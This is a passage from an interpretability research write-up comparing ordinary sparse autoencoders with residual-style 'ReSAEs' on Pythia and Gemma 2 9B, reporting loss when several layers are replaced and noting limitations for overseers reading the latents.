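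The harder test makes all the replacements in a single run, so each SAE receives activations already distorted by the earlier ones. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better at the smallest budgets, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 latents. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 nats with ordinary SAEs. Even an increase of 0.74 nats typically halves the probability the model gives the right token.

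ReSAE's advantage comes partly from subtracting the predictable shifts that earlier replacements cause in later activations. It does this before encoding, so the later SAE's input is closer to its training data. But ReSAEs still did better when every SAE received the original activations, so they also seem to preserve more of what the later layers use.

Like most of the others, these results are averages over text, so they don't show whether decisive tokens benefited. In Pythia, ReSAEs were also usually worse at removing an unwanted association without damaging the rest of a classifier, a task an overseer might want a dictionary for. An overseer may also have to read the latents from several layers, because those at a later layer describe only what is new there, and a concept carried forward from an earlier layer may appear only in the earlier layer's latents.
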